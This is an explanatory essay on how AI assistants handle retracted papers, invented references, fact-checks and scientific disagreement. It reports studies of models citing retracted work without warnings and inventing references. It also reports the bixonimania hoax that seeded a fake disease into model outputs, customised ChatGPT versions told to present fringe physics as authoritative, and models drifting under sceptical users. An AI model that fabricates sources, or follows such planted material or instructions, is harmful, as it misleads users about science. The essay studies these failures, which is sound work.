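| Giving new readers the correction | Everyone sees the same revised text | Answers can differ between users and from day to day |
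| Telling earlier readers | A public correction, which some of them see | Usually nothing, unless the user asks again |

### Why the first two steps are slow

*The Lancet* took 12 years to retract the MMR paper. *Nature* took 18 years to retract a 2006 paper on a protein and memory loss, which had influenced research on Alzheimer's disease. An assistant can't shorten these delays, because it has nothing to find until a notice or a published criticism exists.

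If the assistant itself made the mistake, for instance by leaving out the warning about kidneys, correction may never begin. A kidney specialist who reads a mistake in a newspaper can complain, but often the only person who sees an assistant's answer is the one who asked for it, and she may not know enough to notice the mistake.

A retraction notice may also leave readers unsure what to believe. In 2018, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a 2013 paper on a large trial of the Mediterranean diet because of faults in how the researchers had assigned people to diets. At the same time, it published a reanalysis that reached much the same conclusion. An assistant would be wrong to cite the 2013 paper without mentioning the retraction, or to tell people to ignore the finding.

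Journals use labels such as "correction", "erratum" and "expression of concern" for many different reasons. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) quotes specialists who say publishers have no uniform way of marking a paper. Copies on preprint servers and other websites may carry no mark.

### What models learn about retractions in training

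In 2025, Mike Thelwall, a data scientist at the University of Sheffield, and colleagues gave ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) the titles and abstracts of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised serious concerns. They asked it to assess each paper's quality 30 times (Khedkar, *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*). None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a serious concern about reliability, and the model rated most of the papers internationally excellent or better. The researchers didn't ask about retraction, because they thought an ordinary user wouldn't.

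The researchers also asked ChatGPT whether claims from the retracted papers were true. It said they were true, partly true or consistent with research almost two-thirds of the time, and called them false only 1% of the time. This second result is harder to interpret because journals retract some papers for plagiarism, which doesn't make the findings false, and because other studies may support a claim from a retracted paper.

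The first study left open whether the models knew about the retractions but failed to mention them. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested this by directly asking three models without web access about 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so the retractions had a good chance of appearing in that data.

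GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the papers as retracted, Gemma 3 identified 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. All three missed the same 125 papers. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, its explanation was usually wrong. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to fabricated data, but according to the official notice, the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing.

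A model's statement that a paper is not retracted is almost useless as evidence. GPT OSS gave this answer for about 82% of the retracted papers and nearly all of the sound ones. A reader who thought there was a 10% chance that a journal had retracted a paper should lower that estimate only to about 8% after seeing the answer.

The models rarely made the opposite mistake: when Thelwall tested them on about 34,000 papers that journals had not retracted, only about 0.1% of the usable answers wrongly reported a retraction. But the models did not reach these verdicts by judging the research. When Thelwall asked them whether the same papers contained clear errors in their methods, Gemma 3 reported such errors in at least 97% of the papers in every journal. Thelwall checked a sample of 30 papers and found the alleged errors plausible in only two, so the model is no help in finding the mistakes that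 deserve a retraction.

The comparison set accidentally included three retracted papers whose titles began with the word "RETRACTED". When given the full text, the models identified these papers as retracted in eight of nine attempts, which shows that they could use a label in the text even though they could produce little information about retractions from memory.

Asking a chatbot to screen a list of references has not worked well either. Konradin Metze and colleagues tested 21 chatbots on a list of 132 papers. Retraction Watch, a news site that also maintains a database of withdrawn papers, describes the results in *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. The list contained 100 papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a very long record of retractions, and 32 by other people called J. Boldt. Half of Joachim Boldt's papers on the list had been retracted.

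On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers and about 4.5% of those by the other authors. The difference suggests that the chatbots' answers partly reflected Boldt's reputation. When the researchers asked seven of the chatbots again three months later, some replies were vaguer, describing papers as "worth double-checking". Metze considered such hedging useless. Hedging could help someone who looked up those papers, but only if the chatbots hedged more often about retracted papers than about sound ones.

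### What changes when an assistant can search

An assistant that searches can find a retraction that the model never learned about, but it can also find the retracted paper without the retraction notice.

Weikuan Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. According to MIT Technology Review, the answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. In June 2025, the magazine asked four research tools questions based on the same papers. Elicit cited 5 of the 21 papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none mentioned the retractions.

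*AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, larger test by Gu's group on stem-cell research. The researchers turned the conclusion of each of 93 retracted papers into a question of the form "Which study concludes that…?" The right response was to name the retracted paper and say that the journal had withdrawn it. GPT-4o used retracted papers in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in 46 (62%). Grok 3 used them in 69 and mentioned the retraction in 32 (46%).

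DeepSeek-V3 used only one retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers, so the low count is not evidence of caution. Ranking the three systems by how few retracted papers they cite would put DeepSeek first, although its answers were the least useful.

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, the widest comparison of free tools, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine tools between June and September 2025. They chose the ten most cited retracted papers ever and five retracted shortly before the test. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether the journal had retracted it, and why. The table shows how many of the 15 papers each tool handled correctly on all five questions, and how many it included in its overviews without a warning.

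| Tool | All five answers right | In overviews without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

With only 15 papers, a difference of one or two between tools means little. The overview scores are also generous, because a tool got credit for leaving out a retracted paper even if it had failed to find it. But the three lowest-scoring tools are made for researchers, and none of them handled any paper correctly throughout. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools may rely on their own stored collections of papers, which companies don't update often enough.

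In MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, librarians at a New York cancer centre describe searching for a breast cancer paper that a journal had retracted in May 2025. PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and the publisher's own page both showed a prominent warning. SciSpace returned what appeared to be an old copy of the paper with no warning. When the librarians asked its chat function whether the journal had retracted the paper, it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper."

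Elicit had a newer copy of the paper with the word "RETRACTED" across every page, but its summary didn't mention the retraction. The correction had passed through the journal, the databases and the search, and was lost when the system wrote its answer.

An assistant can also state a correction and still repeat the outdated claim it had learned. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* describes a Copilot answer that gave the correct date of Pope Francis's death but still called him the current pope. An assistant could likewise report the salt trial's retraction in one sentence and recommend the substitute in the next.

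### The invented disease bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, set out to show students how information gets into language models. In early 2024, she and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly gave people sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much screen time. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* gives her account. She made up a university for the preprints because she expected systems to rank universities highly as sources.

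The team also planted clues that any human reader should have noticed. The lead author's name roughly means "the lying loser". The preprints thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one said outright that the entire paper was made up.

By April 2024, assistants were describing the invented disease bixonimania as real. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström found that when she described only symptoms, assistants first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions, then suggested bixonimania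 after ruling those out.

*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra then cited the hoax in a study of dark skin around the eyes, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*. Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made the disease look more real to language models, which is plausible, though she doesn't describe a test of it.

*Cureus* retracted the study on 30 March 2026, and *Nature* reported on the hoax in April. The journal's notice, *Retraction* (2026), refers to "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease" but doesn't name the disease, so a person or an assistant searching for "bixonimania" could miss it. The authors disagreed with the retraction. The preprint server has also taken down both of the team's papers.

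Smithsonian magazine suggests that ChatGPT might still have named bixonimania as a disease in 2025. Neither magazine reports a repeat test after the hoax became public, so they don't show how quickly the assistants stopped naming it. An assistant that searches the web should now recognize the hoax easily, because bixonimania has its own Wikipedia page and many news stories explain it. A model without search may have learned from the blog posts and preprints but not from the stories that exposed them.

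Bixonimania was an unusually easy error to correct, because its inventors knew from the start that it was false and journalists around the world publicised the correction. Even so, the paper that cited its preprints was not retracted until about two years after the hoax began.

### Invented references enter the literature

Assistants' errors also end up in scientific papers. In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit of real papers by Topaz and colleagues, whose test of 26 models' references appears above. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, software scanned 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026, compared each reference with the record for its identification number, and searched four databases for any that didn't match. It counted a reference as invented if its title appeared in none of the four.

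Of 97.1 million references checked, 4,046 were apparently invented, and they appeared in 2,810 papers. Such references are still rare, but they are becoming much more common. The share of papers containing at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). That is about a tenfold rise since 2023. The headline figure, a twelvefold rise, is for the number of invented references per 10,000 papers.

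Most of the affected papers had only one or two invented references, possibly from careless drafting. In CIDRAP's worst example, a 2025 paper on bladder surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented. Each was on the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is worrying because doctors and AI assistants both use reviews as summaries of the evidence.

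The audit couldn't establish who or what had invented the references. The rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the help of language models would have started to appear, but businesses that sell fake papers may also have contributed. The count is also uncertain, because about 9% of the references that the software flagged may be real and, according to Practical Neurology, the researchers didn't estimate how many invented ones it had missed.

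An invented reference can support a false claim in a later answer. If an assistant cited the bladder surgery paper, a reader who checked the link would find a real paper. She would discover the invented reference only if she looked up that paper's own references.

Sometimes the evidence itself is made up. *Retraction* (2026), a September notice about a systematic review by Khalpey, King and Abraham, says that 25 of the review's 35 studies matched no identifiable source. The review's tables labelled them "[Placeholder]". The notice doesn't say whether AI produced them, but a reader reported the problem after publication, so the reviewers and editors had missed it.

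### Whether a fact check changes the answer

Fact-checkers publish corrections much faster than journals do, and anyone can read them online, so assistants are more likely to pick them up. Full Fact (2026) asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about false claims, before and after publishing its own fact checks.

After a fact check on fake images of the Earth, Grok and one Gemini model corrected their answers, while two other Gemini models stayed wrong. On another claim, Grok corrected one error but introduced another. These are individual cases, and the fact checks may not have caused the improvements, since answers also vary from day to day. A fairer test would also follow similar false claims that nobody had fact-checked.

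Assistants check claims much better when given existing fact-checks. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. Giving the models selected summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised the best score from 0.27 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Models with web search alone scored far lower than those given the summaries.

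That test was easy in one respect, because the summaries came from the same organisation whose ratings counted as the right answers. It still shows that the models could use a relevant correction once they had it, but often didn't get one from an ordinary search.

### What a retraction database can fix

A company can apply the same idea to scientific papers. Most papers have a unique identification number, and Retraction Watch lists the numbers of papers that journals have withdrawn. Before an assistant uses a paper, software can check whether the paper's number is on the list and, if it is, add a warning to the text that the model reads.

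Consensus provides some evidence that this works. Its cofounder told MIT Technology Review that it had lacked good retraction data until recently. The company then began combining data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. When the magazine repeated its test in August 2025, Consensus cited 5 of the 21 retracted papers, down from 18 in June. Labenbacher and colleagues tested the July version, so Consensus's score of zero in their study may not reflect the change.

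The five remaining papers show that a database isn't enough. Retraction Watch's cofounder Ivan Oransky avoids calling its database comprehensive, because people have to check the entries by hand and nobody has the money to check everything. The lookup also has to be recent, but most academic search engines don't consult retraction data when someone searches.

Some answers don't cite a paper. A model may repeat the salt finding from its training, or from a news story published before the retraction. The news story has no entry in a retraction database, so the answer would pass the check. Software could look for the study behind the story, but it would sometimes pick the wrong one.

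Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking answers after the model writes them, because developers can't simply delete a retracted finding from a trained model. Such a check could catch the failure the librarians saw in Elicit, where the system received the warning but left it out of the summary. The check would still need a named paper to look up.

Companies must then decide what to do with the retracted papers they find. Leaving them out suits a tool that helps researchers gather evidence, but it suits a general assistant less well. A parent who asks whether MMR vaccines cause autism may have heard of the 1998 paper and needs to know that *The Lancet* retracted it, which she won't learn from an answer that omits the paper.

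Developers would have more reason to build these checks if benchmarks rewarded them. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes the score

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support).

Public data are enough to calculate this score, but it barely distinguishes systems that flag retracted papers from systems that don't. Retractions are so rare that a system that ignores them may score about 0.998, as the paper acknowledges. For example, a system that cites 1,000 papers, two of them retracted, scores 0.998 if it flags neither and 1 if it flags both. A more informative measure would be the share of retracted citations that carry a warning, tested on questions for which retracted papers are relevant. In this example, that share would be 0% with no warnings and 100% with both.

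Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check automatically for invented references before peer review. This should be easier than tracking retractions, because a reference that exists in no database is suspicious from the start. The check would stop the error before anyone has to correct it, and publishers could also run it on papers already in print.

### Telling people who have already heard the error

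These fixes help people who ask once a correction has been made. None of the retraction studies describes an assistant that contacts people about an old answer, and these services don't commonly do so. Someone who asked about salt substitutes in March will normally hear nothing from the assistant about a retraction in May unless she asks again.

Suppose databases record 90% of retractions, a search returns the warning for 80% of those, and the assistant mentions it in 60% of the cases where the search returns it. Someone who first asks after the retraction will then hear about it 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 43% of the time. If only one in ten of the users who asked before the retraction asks again, about 4% of those earlier users will hear about it. If the first three steps worked perfectly, all the new users would hear about the retraction, but only 10% of the earlier users would.

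Newspaper corrections rarely reach everyone who read the original article either, but they are public, so a doctor or a relative may see one and pass it on. This is less likely to happen with an assistant's error, because nobody else knows what the assistant told a particular user.

An assistant could in principle do better than a newspaper, because many services keep a history of each user's conversations. Software could compare the papers cited there with new retractions and warn the user. Zotero, a program researchers use to store references, already warns users when a journal retracts a paper in their collection. An assistant would need permission to send such warnings, since a message about kidney disease could reveal a private matter to someone who shares the user's phone. The warnings would also miss people who deleted their conversations or read an AI summary without signing in.

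Even people who receive a correction may go on using the false information. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained the fire.

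One explanation is that learning the closet was empty ruled out the paint as the cause of the fire without supplying another. Participants relied on the false report less when the researchers gave them a different cause, such as evidence of arson. Costello and colleagues' rebuttals worked well within minutes of a misleading conversation, but a notice may have less effect if it arrives after someone has changed her diet.

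People can be right to keep believing a finding after a retraction, because other trials may support it, but they need to know what the retraction changes. Suppose an assistant tells a user about a salt trial that reported a fall in blood pressure, and the journal later retracts it. If the assistant mentions only the retraction, the user would be left wondering why blood pressure fell. The assistant should also explain that the researchers had mistyped the readings, that the benefit disappeared once they corrected them, and what the other trials found. If its first answer left out the warning about kidneys, it should add that too.

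## How an assistant should report disagreement among scientists

Many scientific questions have no agreed answer. An assistant can't replace a wrong answer with the accepted one, as it could with a mistyped blood pressure reading, so it has to describe the disagreement. A layperson learns very little from the words "experts disagree", which could mean that a handful of people reject a textbook finding or that a whole field can't explain its own experiments.

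### Four situations that look alike

The question of whether human activity is warming the climate is settled, though there are a few dissenters. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, called the human influence "unequivocal". A good answer gives that conclusion first and then the main lines of evidence. If the user has read that the sun is responsible, the answer should explain that climate scientists reject this because satellite measurements since the late 1970s show no rise in the sun's output that could account for the warming. An official source can also depart from a consensus, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did on its page about vaccines and autism, so an assistant can't simply repeat the first agency it finds.

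Physicists have known about high-temperature superconductors since 1986 but still disagree about how they work. These materials carry electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than ordinary superconductors do. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) describes using language models to map this literature. The favoured explanation differed between families of material and changed over time. The mechanism that explains ordinary superconductors dominated at first, then became one of several competing ideas. A good answer would name the main explanations, give the evidence for each, and say roughly how specialists divide and as of what date. It shouldn't pick a winner by counting papers, because a popular explanation can still be wrong.

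Sometimes there is too little evidence to answer a question. In 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on preventive medicine, considered whether doctors should screen healthy adults for vitamin D deficiency. It found no studies that had directly tested whether screening helps, and concluded that the evidence was insufficient. A good answer would say that nobody knows yet and describe the missing study. It would not say "experts disagree", which suggests that two camps have studied the matter and reached different results. It would also avoid treating the lack of evidence as proof that screening doesn't help.

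The fourth situation is a dispute about values that people present as one about facts. In 2018 a large study in *The Lancet* concluded that drinking no alcohol does the least harm to health, and many headlines announced that no amount is safe. The researchers estimated that 914 of every 100,000 non-drinkers would develop an alcohol-related health problem in a year, compared with 918 among people who had one drink a day. The statistician David Spiegelhalter objected that no level of driving is safe either, yet governments don't advise people to stop driving. He and the researchers could agree about the four extra cases and still disagree about whether a daily glass of wine is worth the risk. An assistant should tell the user about the four extra cases per 100,000 and let her decide whether the risk is worth taking. It should also mention that scientists still disagree about whether light drinking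 protects the heart.

If two sides would still disagree after accepting the same numbers, their dispute is probably about values. Many questions have some parts that are settled and others that are not. Specialists might agree that a salt substitute lowers blood pressure, dispute how many strokes it prevents, lack any good trial in people with mild kidney disease, and differ over whether shops should sell it without a warning. An assistant that calls the whole subject settled or controversial will be wrong about most of it.

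### False balance and its opposite

False balance means presenting a settled question as if expert opinion were evenly divided. The best-known evidence of it is *Balance as bias* (2004), in which Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff analysed 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it. Another 35% gave both views but emphasised the human contribution. Only 6% presented just the human contribution, and another 6% presented only doubts about it.

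Journalists learn to quote both sides of a dispute, which protects them when they can't judge the matter themselves, so the reporters weren't necessarily careless. The practice works well for a tax bill, but when 97 specialists hold one view and three hold another, quoting one from each side misrepresents them. When Maxwell Boykoff repeated the analysis for later years, he found that by 2005 and 2006 American newspaper coverage no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus.

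In an experiment published in 2013, Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke tested how news articles about the supposed link between vaccines and autism affected readers' beliefs. Readers of an article that presented both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think that experts were divided, than readers of an article that presented only the evidence against a link.

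An assistant that lists three bullet points for a claim and three against it could suggest that scientists are evenly divided, even if every point accurately reports what somebody argued. A search can add to this impression by returning one page from a national academy and one from a campaign group.

Assistants also have a known tendency to make the opposite mistake and present a live dispute as settled. The models that turned cautious medical abstracts into unqualified generalizations made single studies sound like established knowledge. Telling an assistant to be more definite would reduce false balance about the climate, but it would also make the assistant too certain about disputed claims in superconductor research.

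### What telling people about a consensus does

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of reporting a consensus. Some of the 10,527 participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Others also read that 88% agree that it is a crisis. A control group read neither message.

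The first message moved people's estimates of scientific agreement toward the true figure by 0.47 standard deviations, so the average reader's estimate was closer to that figure than those of about 68% of the control group. It had much less effect on people's own beliefs, which shifted by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations. At 0.10, the average reader is ahead of only 54% of the control group. The message didn't directly increase support for public action.

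Many participants may already have accepted that the climate is changing, leaving little room for a larger effect. The message worked better on people who had underestimated the agreement among scientists, including those with right-leaning views or less trust in climate scientists, so there was no sign of a backlash. But the participants came from online convenience samples, and a single short message isn't much like a conversation in which someone can raise objections.

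Adding that scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference. Another reason for an assistant to be careful with that second figure is that calling climate change a crisis is partly a judgment about how much harm is tolerable. Climatologists can measure how fast the sea is rising, but they have no special authority on that judgment.

### Following the majority, weighing experts or suspending judgment

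A novice who learns that experts disagree could go with the greater number, give some experts more weight than others, or suspend judgment. The case for numbers is partly mathematical. Suppose each expert is right with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent of one another. If *a* experts accept a claim and *b* reject it, then

odds after hearing them = odds before × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(*a* − *b*).

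If each expert is right 60% of the time, and the novice starts at even odds, a vote of seven to three should make her about 84% confident. But this calculation depends only on the margin, so a vote of 52 to 48 should do the same, which hardly anyone would accept. Experts share textbooks, data and teachers, and a small majority among 100 of them could easily come from one shared mistake. Vote counts are therefore a good guide when agreement is overwhelming and rests on several kinds of evidence, but a poor one when the vote is close.

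Weighing experts uses more information. A novice can weigh them using Goldman's five tests, which include track records and conflicts of interest. On potassium, a specialist in kidney disease should count for more than a heart surgeon. But the novice may adjust the weights to suit herself. In the experiment that Anderson cited, people's values strongly affected whether they regarded the same well-qualified scientist as an expert.

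Anderson advised suspending judgment where there is no consensus. That is reasonable for beliefs, but people often have to act anyway. Suppose specialists were divided over whether a salt substitute is dangerous in mild kidney disease. A woman with that condition could leave the packet on the shelf without deciding who is right, because using less salt would be a small inconvenience and a dangerous potassium level could kill her. If specialists were similarly divided over a treatment that was her only chance of recovery, she might be justified in trying it.

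The right policy depends on the situation, so an assistant helps a reader most by telling her which situation she is in. On the climate, counting the experts and weighing their views lead to the same conclusion. On superconductors, she can hold each explanation with partial confidence, and on vitamin D screening she should suspend judgment. None of the three policies settles whether she should drink a daily glass of wine, because that depends partly on how much she enjoys it, which no expert can tell her.

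### Dissenters who turn out to be right

In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium was a main cause of stomach ulcers, which most specialists attributed to acid and stress. They were right, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. An assistant that followed the consensus in 1984 would have told patients that they were probably wrong. If students, journalists and the people who fund research all rely on such assistants, scientists who correctly challenge a consensus might find it harder to be taken seriously.

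The usual reply is that laypeople can rarely pick the right dissenter. Suppose that two in every 100 dissenting claims eventually prove correct, and that a layperson finds 80% of the correct ones convincing but also 30% of the incorrect ones. She will then be convinced by about 31 claims, of which fewer than two are correct, so even with fairly good judgment she would be wrong about 95% of the time when she sided with a dissenter. Famous cases make the odds look better because people remember the vindicated dissenters and forget the rest.

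Marshall and Warren needed specialists to examine their evidence, repeat the work and run trials of antibiotics. Specialists could do this whether or not laypeople believed the claim, so a patient who trusted her doctor in 1984 did nothing to prevent it.

This reply concerns what a layperson should believe, and it doesn't justify leaving dissent out of an answer. In 1984, a good answer would have given the standard view and added that two Australian researchers had found a bacterium in ulcer patients, which others were starting to investigate. A dissenter deserves such a mention for presenting new evidence that specialists haven't yet answered. Someone who repeats an argument that specialists answered years ago has a much weaker claim to one.

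Agreement is also worth less when something other than evidence produced it. The philosopher Boaz Miller (2013) argued in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that a consensus is likely to reflect knowledge when it rests on several independent lines of evidence and the people who share it are socially diverse and apply the same standards of evidence. The consensus on climate change does well by these tests. An assistant could point out that a consensus among a few laboratories that all use the same method would do worse.

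### Fringe physics from a customised ChatGPT

An assistant can describe expert opinion correctly only if it identifies the experts correctly. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) set out to show how easily someone could interfere with that identification. In November 2025 they built two customised versions of ChatGPT 5.1 and gave each one ten papers from viXra, an online archive of "alternative" science. One set was about gravitational waves and the other about the fine structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. The researchers didn't retrain the underlying model, but instructed both versions to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream physics.

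Developers "align" a model when they adjust it to keep racist and other unacceptable material out of its answers. Collins and colleagues argue that anyone who can do this can also adjust the model to promote false claims, which they call "malignment".

Two physicists wrote 11 questions and marked the answers out of ten. On the six about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT 5.1 averaged 7.9, with scores from 6 to 10, while the customised version averaged 1.4, with scores from 0 to 2. The gap was similar for the fine structure constant. When asked whether the constant could be derived from the best way to pack objects together, ordinary ChatGPT answered that the idea had no theoretical basis, and the customised version answered yes.

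Some of the wrong answers were subtler. The customised version agreed that LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves, had recorded real signals, but denied that they were ripples in spacetime. A reader who checked only whether LIGO had detected something would have judged the answer correct.

When the physicists asked ordinary ChatGPT whether a deeper law explains the fine structure constant, it said that the constant was unexplained but probably followed from a deeper theory. The expert answer was "we don't know yet". One physicist scored ChatGPT's answer 6 and the other scored it 10, so even specialists can disagree about whether an answer properly describes what they don't know.

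### Whether a model has to belong to the expert community

Collins and colleagues use their demonstration to argue more broadly that scientists learn what to read and what to ignore through years of face-to-face contact with others in their field. Harry Collins spent 45 years among gravitational wave researchers and, though he isn't a physicist, twice passed a test in which he had to answer questions as one of them would. A language model has never belonged to such a community, and Collins and colleagues think its answers usually follow mainstream science only because mainstream science dominates technical writing on the internet.

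The demonstration gives this argument little support. The researchers told the models which papers to trust and forbade the comparison that would have exposed the fringe claims. A physicist summarising the same papers under the same instructions would have produced much the same text. The results show that a model will follow such instructions, but not that it can't tell fringe physics from mainstream physics. Ordinary ChatGPT's high marks suggest that it largely could in these two fields. A better test would be to give a model a mixture of mainstream and fringe papers, without telling it which to believe, and see whether it could sort them.

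A community's judgments also leave written traces. Physicists cite one another's work, publish in certain journals, review the literature and mostly ignore viXra. Anderson's method for laypeople relies on traces like these, and a model could learn from them without direct contact with physicists. Mainstream science dominates technical writing partly because producing that writing is one purpose of universities and journals.

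The argument is stronger where scientists' judgments have left few traces in writing. Everyone in a small field may know that one laboratory's measurements are unreliable, although nobody has said so in print. A new claim may have no citations yet, and on subjects such as supplements, sellers may write more than scientists do. In each case, people in the field know things that a model can't find. Collins and colleagues offer some evidence of the problem. They asked several models to write up an invented LIGO discovery of a 1,000-solar-mass black hole orbiting a 10-solar-mass neutron star. Responses from only one or two models mentioned that no neutron star can be so heavy, and none mentioned that LIGO couldn't have detected the system. But the request presented the discovery as real, so the models may have followed its false premise.

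Belonging to a scientific community also gives people a reason to refuse to misrepresent its views. A physicist who passed off viXra papers as accepted science would lose her colleagues' respect. A model has no standing to lose, a point Butlin and Viebahn made about assertion, so the companies that decide which instructions their models follow have to prevent such misrepresentation.

The study doesn't establish how many people such a model would deceive. Its non-physicist authors report that they couldn't have spotted the errors without help, but no other laypeople took part. Collins and colleagues also see no reason to think anyone is currently encountering these models outside the study.

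### What companies ask of their assistants

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes factual questions from matters of taste and moral questions. On factual questions, the assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On most moral questions, it should give relevant context without taking a side. When a topic has several significant viewpoints, it should present the best arguments for each and give them attention in proportion to their "level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI also warns against false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists.

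OpenAI's rules would prevent most false balance about the climate but are less clear about harder cases. Public acceptance can differ from the evidence, as it does on evolution in some countries, and OpenAI didn't specify whether it meant acceptance by experts or by the public. Whether moderate drinking is safe is partly a factual question and partly a matter of taste. An assistant that treated it as wholly factual would tell people not to drink, while one that treated it as wholly a matter of taste might not mention the risk.

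On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision organised around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should still approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can ask it to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. If someone mentions that she doubts vaccines and then asks whether they are safe, the model should therefore give her the same answer as anyone else, though it can address her particular doubts.

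Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared two versions of the spec and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The same criticism applies to scientific disagreement, because the 2025 version illustrated factual questions with whether the Earth is flat, which doesn't show a model how to report a dispute about superconductors. Mowshowitz also contrasted OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which asks for a model that is honest and thoughtful.

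Collins and colleagues exploited the freedom that OpenAI gives developers. In the 2025 version, OpenAI acknowledged that a developer could override the objective default without the user knowing, though it prohibited some forms of deception. It also wrote that outsiders who customise ChatGPT itself must not introduce biases that undermine people's ability to form informed opinions. A month later, the customised models gave fringe answers through ChatGPT's own website. One remedy would be a notice telling users that somebody has restricted the sources behind an answer.

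A published rule describes how a developer intends its models to behave, but the models may not fully follow it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Tests of how models report disagreement

Cheon (2026, *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*) tested whether models shift towards false balance when a user sounds sceptical. Cheon put questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution to three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and varied only how the user sounded: neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The 135,000 answers showed no such shift in single exchanges. On climate change, Llama used almost three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user sounded strongly sceptical as when the user sounded neutral. Qwen's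 use of such language rose by less than half as much, and Mistral's barely changed.

Longer conversations were less reassuring. Over five increasingly sceptical messages about the climate, Llama rebutted myths more firmly but stated basic facts less firmly, and Qwen became less firm overall. In single exchanges, Llama rebutted vaccine myths slightly less firmly when the user sounded sceptical, but rebutted climate myths more firmly. A parent who argues with an assistant about vaccines is therefore probably among the users most exposed to weaker answers, because of both the topic and the length of the conversation.

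Cheon also examined the models' internal activity for signs of the user's scepticism. A simple classifier could tell sceptical conversations from neutral ones perfectly in Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time in Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral seemed steady because it largely failed to detect the scepticism. That would explain why its behaviour changed once the scepticism had built up over five messages.

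These models are much smaller than the ones behind popular assistants, and Cheon mainly counted assertive phrases, which can also appear in a bad explanation. A bigger limitation is that all three subjects are settled, so a model that described every scientific question as settled would pass. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* covers an ongoing dispute, but it analysed a large collection of papers and didn't test what an assistant tells someone who asks about the dispute.

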